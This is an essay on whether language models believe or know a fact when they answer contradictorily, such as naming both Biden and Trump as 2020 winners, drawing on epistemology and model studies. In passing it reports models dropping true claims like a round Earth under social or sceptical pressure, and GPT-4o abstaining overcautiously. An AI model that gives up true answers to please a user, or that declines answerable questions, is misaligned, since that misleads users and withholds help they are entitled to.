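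David Makinson introduced the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose a historian writes a book about the 2020 election that makes 300 claims, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She has good reason to believe each claim, but also to write in the preface that the book contains at least one mistake.

Many philosophers think both people are reasonable. Because small risks of error add up, they give up the principle that anyone who believes two claims should also believe that both are true. Others keep the principle and reject the Lockean thesis. They think the player should believe only that each ticket will very probably lose.

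Neither paradox justifies believing both that Biden won and that Trump won. If n claims can't all be true, at most n − 1 of them are, so the average of a coherent person's credences in them can't exceed (n − 1)/n. For the 1,001 lottery beliefs, this limit is about 0.999, so a person can be nearly certain of each one. The limit falls to two thirds for three claims, as in the voting paradox, and to one half for two. The historian also doesn't know which of her 300 claims to withdraw, whereas a model that accepts two winners has only two to check.

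### Neither, both, fragmented or in between

One view is that the model believes neither answer. The best argument for this comes from Donald Davidson, who held that beliefs come in systems and that we can't make sense of isolated ones that don't fit with the rest. A model that says "yes" when asked whether Biden won an election, and "yes" again when asked whether Trump won the same election, seems to have no view of who won.

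People contradict themselves and still have beliefs, so a model's contradictory answers don't show that it has none. Nor does the fact that it learned only to predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for truth, and humans still track the truth in some domains. Suppose a model has credences of 0.9 and 0.7 in contradictory answers about who won the 2020 US presidential election. If it also names Biden when asked who was sworn in as president in January 2021 and whose vice-president was Kamala Harris, the simplest explanation is that it believes Biden won.

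Perhaps the model believes both answers and is irrational. This view applies one standard to every question. If a probability of 0.9 for "yes" is enough for a belief that Paris is in France, it should be enough for a belief about an election, whatever else the model accepts. But it is then hard to say how the contradictory beliefs would affect what the model does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. No possible world has both men winning the same election, so the definition can't be used to predict how someone who believed both would act.

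A chatbot's behaviour doesn't help much in deciding which of the two answers it believes, either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but that if the model takes no actions, it isn't obvious which assertion reflects its true belief. There is more evidence when a model uses software tools. If it fills in "Biden" whenever a form asks for the 46th president, then its "yes" when asked whether Trump was the 46th president looks more like a habit of agreeing than a belief.

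David Lewis described a third possibility from his own case. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He held that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. He never believed all three claims together, and when he considered them together, he changed his mind about the directions.

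Stalnaker defended a similar view, and Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can be useful, because if a mind tends to accept whatever it takes in, it is better for a false belief to stay in one fragment than to spread. Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga describe a fragmented mind by listing which information is available for which purpose. For example, many English speakers can't think of a word that ends in "mt" but know at once that "dreamt" does.

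The idea that a model's beliefs are fragmented suits switching well. A model might have access to the information that Biden won the 2020 election when a question reads like a news report, and to the claim that Trump won when it reads like a forum post. But anyone who gives each prompt its own fragment can describe every possible pattern of answers and predict none of them, so a fragment should cover many questions. If the model names Trump as the winner in the forum setting, it should also name him there as the man who took office in January 2021. The idea doesn't suit a split, where both answers come from one prompt, and it is a strained explanation of double acceptance, where the two prompts differ only in the name.

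Eric Schwitzgebel proposes that some people are in between believing something and not believing it. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, such as saying that something is true, acting on it and being surprised if it turns out false. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old acquaintance's surname may still recognise it on a list long after they can no longer recall it unaided. At some stage it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe the acquaintance has that name. A model that ranks the right answer first when shown a list, but seldom writes it when asked an open question, is in much the same position.

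The objection is that "in between" describes the pattern without explaining it. The term also fits double acceptance poorly, since the model then responds to each claim nearly as a full believer would. For a plain split, "unsure" is a better everyday word.

### Characters and instances

All four verdicts assume that any beliefs would belong to the model itself. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) reject that assumption in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, arguing that a chatbot plays characters that can appear to have beliefs, while the system that produces the characters has none of its own.

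"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot to someone who plays twenty questions without having chosen an object. The chatbot keeps its answers consistent with one another, and when the other player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object. On this view, a model that is split over who won the 2020 election doesn't settle on a speaker who thinks Biden won or one who thinks Trump did until it produces an answer.

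The role-play account explains certain mistakes well. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may answer that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe such a model as playing a well-informed person from 2018. However, they concentrate on base models, and later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, appear in nearly every conversation. If that assistant answers the same question with Biden in one reply and Trump in the next, saying that the model played two characters redescribes the contradiction without explaining it.

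The assistant might also be a single mind present in many conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines this view and accepts the consequence that the mind's beliefs in two conversations can contradict each other. The paper argues that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since both differences come from different experiences. This reply is reasonable when the conversations contain different material. It is less convincing when a model splits its probability between contradictory answers to one question, because two runs of the same prompt begin with identical text and differ only in which tokens the software happens to draw.

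When a model reasons before answering, though, the sampled reasoning can make a real difference to its answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports an experiment in which two models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. After each piece, the model was asked several times how probable the answer was. About half of the variation in the replies about a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. So if a model's reasoning leads to Biden in six of every ten runs and to Trump in the other four, one could say that each run ends in a belief and that the contradiction is between runs. However, the cases in the experiment were uncertain, unlike the result of a past election.

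### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein approach the question from the inside. They ask what an internal state of a model would have to be like to do the work of a belief, and they give four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about facts that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, it covers statements built with "and", "or" and "not", and it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
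- Uniformity: one method of reading the state works across subjects, so that a probe for claims about cities also works for claims about elections.
- Use: the model draws on the state in working out what to write.

A model's answers are only indirect evidence about such a state, but each kind of conflict puts pressure on a different condition:

| Conflict | Condition under pressure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
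| Split | Accuracy | The probabilities are coherent, but the loser of a well-documented election gets 0.40. |
| Double acceptance | Coherence | Two incompatible claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. |
| Double rejection | Coherence | A claim and its negation have probabilities that sum to less than one. |
| Switching between two wordings | Coherence | The answer depends on the wording and not the meaning. |
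| Switching during a long conversation | Uniformity | A probe that worked at the start may give reversed readings later. |

A split is the weakest evidence against the model having beliefs, because the accuracy condition concerns a whole set of facts and one bad error hardly changes the average. Double acceptance is stronger evidence, since coherence is meant to let us treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that if a model's beliefs about "seven is larger than two" and a reworded version differed, we wouldn't know what it really believed. But they don't expect any model to be perfectly coherent, just as people aren't, so one incoherent pair of probabilities doesn't show that a model has no beliefs.

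The last row concerns the conversations in which Lampinen and colleagues saw the direction for truth reverse on the topic under discussion. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a reversed direction as a second way of storing truth, so a reversal that depends on the subject violates their uniformity requirement. They also acknowledge that this requirement is for our convenience. A model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that a probe could read.

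### Whether confidence affects what a model does

Use is the hardest condition to test, because nobody has a good overall account of how a model arrives at its output. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied one small decision, whether to answer a question or decline. They asked 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to four models, including GPT-4o, and recorded the probability each model gave to the option it chose. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

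In the first round, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. When its first-round confidence was ten points lower, it was about twelve points more likely to abstain. The question's difficulty and topic were much weaker predictors of abstention.

To test whether confidence influenced abstention, the researchers changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised the figure to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

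Something inside the model clearly affects the decision, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the fifth option, abstaining, so the direction they found could partly represent a preference for abstaining. Shifting activations along it would then change how often the model abstained, regardless of its confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from abstaining to the other options, but this measure includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the behaviour they are trying to explain. They used activations from the second round so that the direction would come from the same setting in which they applied it. A direction from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, would have been a cleaner test of whether confidence affects the decision.

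Another of their experiments avoids the problem. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level from 0 to 100%. Whether a model abstained depended on both the stated level and its confidence in the first round, before it had been given any such instruction. GPT-4o was overcautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even if the required level was only about 46%.

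So confidence functions at least partly as a degree of belief should. The experiments don't show whether this holds for a contradictory pair of answers. A model that was highly confident in "yes" for both Biden and Trump would pass this test for both answers by committing to both. To show that it believed either answer, one would have to find that the answer influenced the model's other outputs, such as what it writes about the presidency in 2022.

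### Stability as a test of belief

Hannes Leitgeb adds the requirement that a belief should last. On what he calls the Humean thesis, after David Hume, a high credence is not enough, because it must also stay high when one supposes other things that one hasn't ruled out:

S believes P if and only if Pr(P | x) > t for every x that S does not disbelieve

This deals with the lottery. Suppose the player hasn't ruled out that ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win. Given that one of them wins, the chance that ticket 1 loses is one half, which is not above a threshold of 0.5. So she doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose, however unlikely it is to win.

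The stability test also applies to a model that accepts both answers. If Trump won, the probability that Biden won is zero, so a model that doesn't rule out a Trump victory has no stable belief that Biden won. The same is true with the names swapped. By this test, a model that accepts both answers believes neither.

When the credences are split, with 0.55 for Biden, 0.40 for Trump and 0.05 for anyone else, and the threshold is 0.5, whether the model believes that Biden won can depend on whether an unrelated coin toss is considered. Without the coin, the model disbelieves that Trump won, because it gives 0.60 to his not having won. Supposing that the winner was Biden or Trump raises Biden's probability to 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, and supposing that it was Biden or someone other than Trump raises it to 0.92, so Biden's victory counts as a stable belief. With a fair coin included, the model can also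 suppose that either Trump won or the coin landed heads. This has a probability of 0.70, so the model hasn't ruled it out, but supposing it lowers Biden's probability to 0.275/0.70, or 0.39, and the belief that he won is no longer stable.

Critics of Leitgeb have objected to this dependence on which propositions are under consideration. The dependence has little effect on strong beliefs. With probabilities of 0.97 for Biden and 0.02 for Trump, the same supposition leaves Biden at 0.95.

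*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* turns the test into a score by taking the claims a model doesn't disbelieve and measuring what share of them leave the belief above the threshold. In the paper's example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, so its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

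The researchers tested twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A probe sorted statements into true, false and neither, and the researchers treated "neither" as suspended judgement. They estimated conditional probabilities by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P." The models' median average stability score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word meanings. A claim's probability without any added condition explained less than half of the differences in stability within each subject.

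They then checked whether the score predicted behaviour. They paired claims that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and had a simulated user disagree three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's first reply changed more for the less stable claim. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026 in the three subjects. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so a model that became more confident in its answer when challenged scored as if it had become less confident.

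The score handles contradictory answers poorly because it gives every claim equal weight, so a direct rival counts no more than a claim about an unrelated city. If "Oslo is in Sweden" is one of 1,000 other claims that a model doesn't disbelieve, it can lower the score for "Oslo is in Norway" by only 0.001. Leitgeb's strict test would instead reject the belief that Oslo is in Norway altogether.

### Beliefs under pressure

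Some beliefs ought to be harder to shift than others. Giving up 2 + 2 = 4 would mean giving up most of arithmetic, whereas learning that a friend has moved changes very little. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) calls the harder-to-shift kind core beliefs and tests whether models protect them, using five claims that a model should defend: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is not flat, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened and Barcelona is not the capital of Spain.

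They tried to talk eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of each claim. In different prompts, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing. They offered no evidence about the claim itself. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

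Every model dropped a claim at least once. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Several newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but not the arguments about knowledge. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as positions to defend by argument rather than as fixed, and dropped them when they ran out of replies.

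The results show that the models can give in, but not how often. Each model had five runs per claim, and giving in once counted the same as giving in all five times. The paper also describes conversations as stopping when the model first gives in, but elsewhere as always running for 20 turns. Endorsing a flat Earth and suspending judgement about it were put in one category, although only a model that endorses it has given contradictory answers.

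The researchers did not test people either. A philosophy student who can't answer a sceptic may agree to suspend judgement about whether the Earth is round and still book a round-the-world flight. Her answer in the seminar is poor evidence of what she believes, and a model's answer at the end of a long argument may be poor evidence too. The experiments by Dutta and colleagues support this comparison, since models that had abandoned correct answers under pressure usually answered correctly again in a new conversation. A belief that returns in this way is fragile within a conversation, but the model has hardly given it up.

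## Whether such a model knows the fact

Most philosophers hold that people can know only what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example that many people were confident Hillary Clinton would win in 2016, but she lost, so nobody knows that she won. Likewise, nobody can know that Trump won the 2020 election, because he didn't. A model that gives high probability to both Biden and Trump as the winner can therefore know at most that Biden won.

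Here is an argument that it doesn't know even this:

1. A model knows that Biden won only if it believes that he won.
2. It believes that he won only if it has ruled out anything plainly incompatible with this, such as a Trump victory.
3. It gives a high probability to a Trump victory, so it hasn't ruled one out.
4. Therefore, it doesn't know that Biden won.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers have challenged the first two, and the third is true of some conflicts and not others.

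### Knowing without believing

Colin Radford challenged the first premise in 1966 with the case of Jean, a student who feels certain that he knows no English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth I died, he answers "1603" and thinks he is guessing. That answer and many of his others are right, so he must have learned the dates and retained them. Radford concluded that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but didn't believe it.

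David Armstrong replied that the case is too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put a similar story to people on a university campus. Kate has studied the date for an exam, panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" as what she takes to be a guess. The researchers asked 30 people whether Kate knew the date, and 87% said yes. When they asked another 30 whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. But 77% said yes when asked whether she "thought" so, so part of the gap may come from the word "believe". *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) adds four studies and concludes that philosophers shouldn't take the first premise for granted.

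Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the premise that knowledge requires belief. They argue that Kate, the examinee, believes the date in a dispositional sense, which doesn't require her to feel sure of it at the time. When they asked people about belief in this sense, the answers fitted the premise. But their reply also makes the premise easier to satisfy. If Kate can believe something that she takes for a guess, a model may be able to believe that Biden won while giving that answer only a modest probability.

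Kate and Jean seem to know the date because they learned it, and in Jean's case the evidence is his record on other questions. Such a record can also distinguish two models that give the same probabilities. In an invented example, two models each give their preferred candidate a probability of 0.55 in twenty elections. The first model's candidate won eleven of them, and the second's won all twenty. The first model is well calibrated but does only slightly better than a coin flip. The second is like Jean, because it has learned the results but is underconfident. Radford's example therefore supports saying that a model knows the fact only if the model is right more often than its probabilities suggest.

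Jean also never answers with a second date, so another of the campus stories is closer to a model with conflicting answers. Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that the athletes in her classes are as capable as her other students, and she says so, but she treats them as less intelligent. Of the respondents, 63% said she knows they are as capable, and 23% said she believes it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain such answers with an idea from Gilbert Ryle, who thought of knowledge as a capacity to get something right and belief as a tendency. Juliet has the capacity to act on what she has learned about athletes, though she tends not to. On this account, a model that switches between Biden and Trump might know that Biden won. Experiments by Dutta and colleagues also support this view, since models that had given up a correct answer under pressure nearly always produced it again in at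 least one later test.

The capacity has to involve more than being able to produce the right name, since a coin with "Biden" on one side and "Trump" on the other can land with the right name up. A model more plausibly has the capacity if it names Biden under nearly every neutral wording and gives a different name only under pressure.

### Believing both answers

The second premise is hard to defend as a claim about belief. According to the reference article *Knowledge and Belief*, it is "possible and not uncommon" to believe something and its contradictory, but nobody can both believe something and not believe it at the same time. David Lewis's fragmented beliefs about the streets of Princeton are an example of believing contradictory things.

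Someone could weaken the premise to apply only when a believer considers both claims together. Lewis would satisfy this version, because he changed his mind when he considered them together. A model that accepts both winners might satisfy it too, since it answered the questions in separate prompts. But if the model still answered "yes" to both questions in a single prompt, fragmentation would no longer excuse the contradiction.

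If we drop the second premise, we can still restate the argument in terms of knowledge instead of belief. Perhaps a model can believe that Biden won without ruling out a Trump victory, but can't know that Biden won unless it rules one out. This version depends on the relevant alternatives theory of knowledge rather than on a theory of belief.

### Doubt about one answer and acceptance of two

The third premise fits double acceptance much better than it fits a split. In a hypothetical split of 0.55 for Biden and 0.40 for Trump, the model doesn't accept that Trump won, but it isn't sure that Biden did, which may be enough to deny it knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) lists a definition by A. J. Ayer on which a person must be sure of something to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise says that the belief required for knowledge is closer to a commitment than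 to fairly high confidence. By either standard, 0.55 is too low, so the argument's conclusion holds for this split even though the model doesn't accept the rival answer.

It is harder to say how small the rival answer's probability must be for the model to know the fact. GPT-4o gave the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere a probability of 0.7%, and it would be harsh to deny for that reason alone that it knew the height. But a high probability isn't enough for knowledge. The player in the lottery paradox is 99.9% confident that her ticket will lose, which is higher than GPT-4o's probability for the correct height, and we wouldn't normally say before the draw that she knows it will.

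In double acceptance, with yes-probabilities of 0.9 for Biden and 0.7 for Trump (also invented), the model does seem to accept the rival answer. But the 0.7 might come from a lean towards "yes". One check is to ask the model whether someone who never ran won the election. If it also answers "yes" to that, its "yes" for Trump is weak evidence about whether it has ruled him out.

### Safety

A true belief can fail to be knowledge because it is true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* attributes this view to Bertrand Russell, Keith Lehrer and many others. The traditional solution is to require that the belief also be justified, but the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a counterexample in the eighth century. Travellers in a desert mistake a mirage for water, and when they reach the spot they find real water under a rock. They had a reason to believe there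 was water there, but their belief was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases like this famous in 1963, and philosophers have since proposed other conditions to exclude luck.

In 1999, Ernest Sosa proposed safety as one condition for knowledge. Roughly, a belief is safe if the believer couldn't easily have been wrong. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends as clearest, S's belief that p is safe if p is true in all nearby possible situations where S believes p.

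Taken literally, this is too lenient for a model that switches between answers. When the model answers "Trump", it presumably doesn't believe that Biden won, so its mistake doesn't count against the safety of its belief that Biden won. The obvious fix is to ask whether the model could easily have given a false answer to the same question.

A model that splits its probability between contradictory answers fails this test at temperature 1. If it gives Trump a probability of 0.40, it names him in 40% of its runs. At temperature 0, it might name Biden every time, but a small change in its probabilities could then change the answer in every run.

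When a model switches answers between prompts, the result of the safety test depends on how much the prompt has to change. If replacing "election" with "race" is enough to get "Trump", the model could very easily have been wrong. If it takes a long conversation full of false claims, the correct answer to a plain question may still be safe. Philosophers haven't settled which situations count as nearby even for people, so the test will give no clear result for some prompts.

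Juan Comesaña argues that knowledge doesn't require safety. In his example, Judy gives every guest correct directions to a Halloween party, but has instructions to move the party if she sees Michael. One guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is once he has the directions, even though his belief could easily have been false.

A user of a switching model can be in much the same position as the party guest. He asks who won "the election" and learns that it was Biden, but the model would have answered "Trump" if he had written "the race". Anyone who thinks the guest has knowledge should be open to saying the same of the user. The cases differ in that Judy would have had a reason to send the guest elsewhere, while the change of wording is no reason for a different answer.

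### Reliability

Reliabilists replace justification with a requirement about how the belief came about. On the simplest version, a person knows p if p is true, she believes it, and a reliable process produced the belief. Fred Dretske favoured this kind of approach partly because it allows a frog or a dog to know things it can't justify.

It is often unclear which process to assess, a difficulty that philosophers call the generality problem. These invented figures all describe one model:

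| Process | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | 80% |
| Answering questions about who won a US presidential election | 98% |
| Answering differently worded questions about the 2020 winner | 60% |

The model looks reliable about presidential elections in general and unreliable about this one. Results in real tests also depend on the measure chosen, since the models tested by Hagström and colleagues were correct much more often in the standard wording than in every wording. The last row of the table seems the most relevant to whether a model knows who won in 2020, because it covers that question in the forms people might use. In the second row, correct answers about other years could hide the switching between answers about 2020.

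In double acceptance, a model that says "yes" to both Biden and Trump is right once and wrong once, so its yes-or-no answers about the two men are no more accurate than guessing. It could still answer the open question "Who won?" reliably if it always names Biden.

### Relevant alternatives

A third approach requires the knower to rule out only the relevant alternatives. To know by sight that a phone is an iPhone 6S, someone must be able to tell it from an iPhone 7, but she needn't rule out that there is no phone and a demon is deceiving her. There is no agreed rule for which alternatives are relevant, but a Trump victory must be one here, since Trump was Biden's main opponent.

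A model that gives Trump a 0.40 probability of having won hasn't ruled him out, and one that answers "yes" when asked whether he won has affirmed that he did. A switching model rules him out under one prompt and not under another. We could say that it knows the result in one context and not in the other, much as a person can know something at home and be unable to use it in an exam. But the model's knowledge is then of little use to someone who can't tell which context her prompt has created.

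A correct answer from such a model can also be lucky, like Henry's belief in an example by Alvin Goldman. Henry drives through a county full of barn fronts that look like real barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and correctly believes that he sees one. Most philosophers deny that he knows it, because he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Similarly, if a model answered "Trump" to nine of every ten wordings of a question, it would be right by luck when it answered "Biden" to the tenth.

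### Carrying information

Some people would say that a model can't know anything and only carries information, as a dictionary does. A dictionary contains the spelling of thousands of words, but nobody thinks it knows how to spell. If a misprint gave one word two spellings, we would call the dictionary faulty and wouldn't ask which spelling it believed. On this view, a model that names both Biden and Trump as the winner of an election is also a faulty source, and only its readers can know who won.

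The comparison with a dictionary is weaker for a model that uses the information it stores. A model that contains the result of the 2020 election may be able to use it to answer related questions and correct an article that names the wrong winner, whereas a dictionary can't apply its entries to a new question. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge may require only that the information is stored and available to guide action. A dictionary doesn't meet the second condition because it takes no actions.

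Reliabilism doesn't imply that dictionaries know things. Dretske required much less for knowledge than most philosophers do, but he still required belief. So whether a language model knows a fact on his account depends on whether it has beliefs, and its reliability doesn't show whether it does.

The dictionary comparison fits best when neither answer affects anything else the model writes. If a model outputs "yes" for both candidates but neither victory affects its other answers, it seems fair to say that the model merely contains two conflicting sentences.

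People often use "know" to mean less than any of these theories require. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer may be the number who write "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some philosophers accept this as a second, weaker sense, and others call it loose talk. In this sense, a model that answers "Biden" knows who won. But the weak sense is useless for a model that also answers "Trump", because whether it knows would depend on which answer someone happened to read.

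### Five definitions for language models

Research on language models has often used "know" in a similarly undemanding sense. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) trace much of this work to a 2019 test in which a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They point out that a model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but a reworded version with "Hamburg".

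They therefore took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and adapted them to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, whether they agreed with each. These are the main results:

| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies p is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
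| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it and has a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge bank | p is in the model's store of known claims | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | The model probably has coherent true beliefs about p and about relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

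Under the first definition, a model that accepts both answers can't know the fact. If it believes that Trump won, it believes something that implies Biden lost, so it can't know that Biden won. The definition includes the disputed second premise of the argument above. Fierro and colleagues left the consequences for related beliefs out of their survey to keep it short, so respondents didn't judge that part of the definition.

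A test for coherent true belief would measure the model's confidence in a claim, in what follows from it and in anything that conflicts with it. Fierro and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct about the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the researchers concluded that the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals.

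That seems too harsh. People say "mammals don't lay eggs" just as they say "birds fly", without denying that there are exceptions. When asked to explain step by step, the same model wrote that platypuses belong to a group of mammals that lay eggs. The researchers accepted this as a justification and concluded that the model knew the fact by the second definition.

The first definition is also too strict for people. The historian in the preface paradox believes that her book contains a mistake. Together with any 299 of her 300 claims, this belief implies that the remaining claim is false. If separate beliefs can be combined, as the researchers did with the platypus, then by this definition she knows none of her claims. The definition works better for contradictory answers about the 2020 election, because "Biden won" and "Trump won" allow no exceptions and conflict directly.

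The second definition could be too lenient. A model might soundly explain why Biden won, citing the electoral votes, and still have a true belief with a rationale in that case even if it later wrote a bad explanation of why Trump won under another prompt. An explanation written on request also doesn't show why the model gave its original answer. Fierro and colleagues also suggest tracing the answer to training text, which would avoid that problem.

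For the virtue definition, they suggest showing that an answer comes from training text that the model can recognise as reliable, perhaps with a probe. In the election example, that would mean showing that "Biden" comes from news reports and that the model distinguishes them from forum posts. They leave open how to test for virtue, so nobody can yet apply the most popular definition in their survey with confidence.

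The useful prediction standard for knowledge is like the coherent true belief standard, except that only relevant claims count and an occasional failure is allowed. Llama-3 was judged to know that platypuses are mammals by this standard, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. A model that accepts both Biden and Trump as the winner would do worse, because hardly anything is more relevant to Biden's victory than whether Trump won.

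On its most extreme reading, the knowledge-bank definition means that a model knows whatever it outputs, so it could know both that Biden won and that Trump won. Fierro and colleagues advise against using this definition, which they credit to Timothy Williamson. It doesn't fit his view well, since he holds in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one knows something only if it is true.

In the same survey, 54% of philosophers said that language models didn't know anything at the time, and 11% said that they did. Among computer scientists, 34% said that they did and 31% that they didn't, a difference of about one person. More respondents said that such models could know things in theory, including 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and research groups, so the figures may not represent either profession. Models have improved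 a great deal since 2024, but that may not have changed many philosophers' minds, since three quarters of them didn't say that models could know things even in theory.

### Consistency as a working test

Several researchers have proposed measuring a model's consistency, which is easier to measure than virtue or safety. In *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model doesn't know the answer if it gives contradictory replies to questions with the same meaning. In their example, ChatGPT named two different men, both incorrectly, in response to two wordings of a question about who wrote the lyrics to an Indian patriotic song.

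One method asks a model several paraphrases of a question and measures how much its answers vary in meaning, much as semantic entropy does for a single wording. The more the answers vary, the less likely the model is to know the fact. Where possible, the researchers also measured how unusual the question's wording was for the model.

The method's score measures how well it picked out wrong answers. A perfect detector would score 100, and random picks would score about the percentage of answers that were wrong. On two sets of factual questions, the method scored 56 and 59 for GPT-4, compared with 38 and 23 for random picks. For Llama 2 13B, it scored 40 and 52 on the same sets and did worse than sampling several answers to the original wording, which scored 59 and 65.

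Contradictory replies are thus some evidence that an answer is wrong, but the proposal treats them as a sign that the model doesn't know the fact. This doesn't follow, because the models that abandoned correct answers in the experiments by Dutta and colleagues very likely still stored the facts. Like semantic entropy, the proposal also fails to detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

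Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, set two standards to account for wrong answers that a model gives consistently. A good source should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. Inconsistency is useful in the second case because it warns users that the model's answers may be wrong.

The researchers tested 26 models on 3,000 questions that the models' training text probably covered and 3,000 that it couldn't have covered, such as who leads a given country in 2040. After each answer, they gave the model 20 multiple-choice versions of the question. Each version contained the model's original answer, three similar wrong answers and an "unsure" option. The consistency score was the share of the 20 versions in which the model chose its original answer.

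The models tended to be more consistent when they were right. But models that were more consistent when right were also more consistent when wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no examples. Larger models were more consistent in both cases.

This makes consistency less informative, as an invented comparison shows. Two models are each right 60% of the time. The smaller one is consistent in 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and the larger one in 98% and 90%:

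P(right | consistent), smaller model = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20) = 0.73

P(right | consistent), larger model = 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.36) = 0.62

For the larger model, learning that an answer is consistent raises the chance that it is right by only two percentage points.

The multiple-choice test could also miss a conflict. A model that gives high probability to both Biden and Trump would appear consistent if the three wrong options were Mike Pence, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. The test would detect the conflict only if the options included the competing answer the model produces.

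### Tests that contradict one another

If "the model doesn't know" describes a fact about the model, different tests for it should mostly agree. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?*, compared six:

- A cut-off for the probability of the model's answer.
- A cut-off for its stated confidence.
- A classifier trained on its activations.
- Asking the model whether its answer is correct.
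- Asking whether it needs more information.
- Adding "none of the above" to the options.

Researchers ran the tests on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about academic subjects and everyday situations. On the everyday questions, one pair of tests agreed about 98% of the time for Mistral-7B, while other pairs agreed only 7% of the time.

The extreme figures partly reflect how often each test classifies the model as ignorant. If one test does so on almost every question and another on almost none, they will nearly always disagree, even if both rank the questions in the same order. High agreement can be just as uninformative, because two tests that each classified the model as ignorant on a separate random 95% of the questions would agree about 90% of the time.

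The tests could also disagree for a philosophical reason. Stated confidence may measure whether the model is sure, while the classifier may detect information that the model stores but doesn't express. Jean would fail a test for confidence but pass one for stored information.

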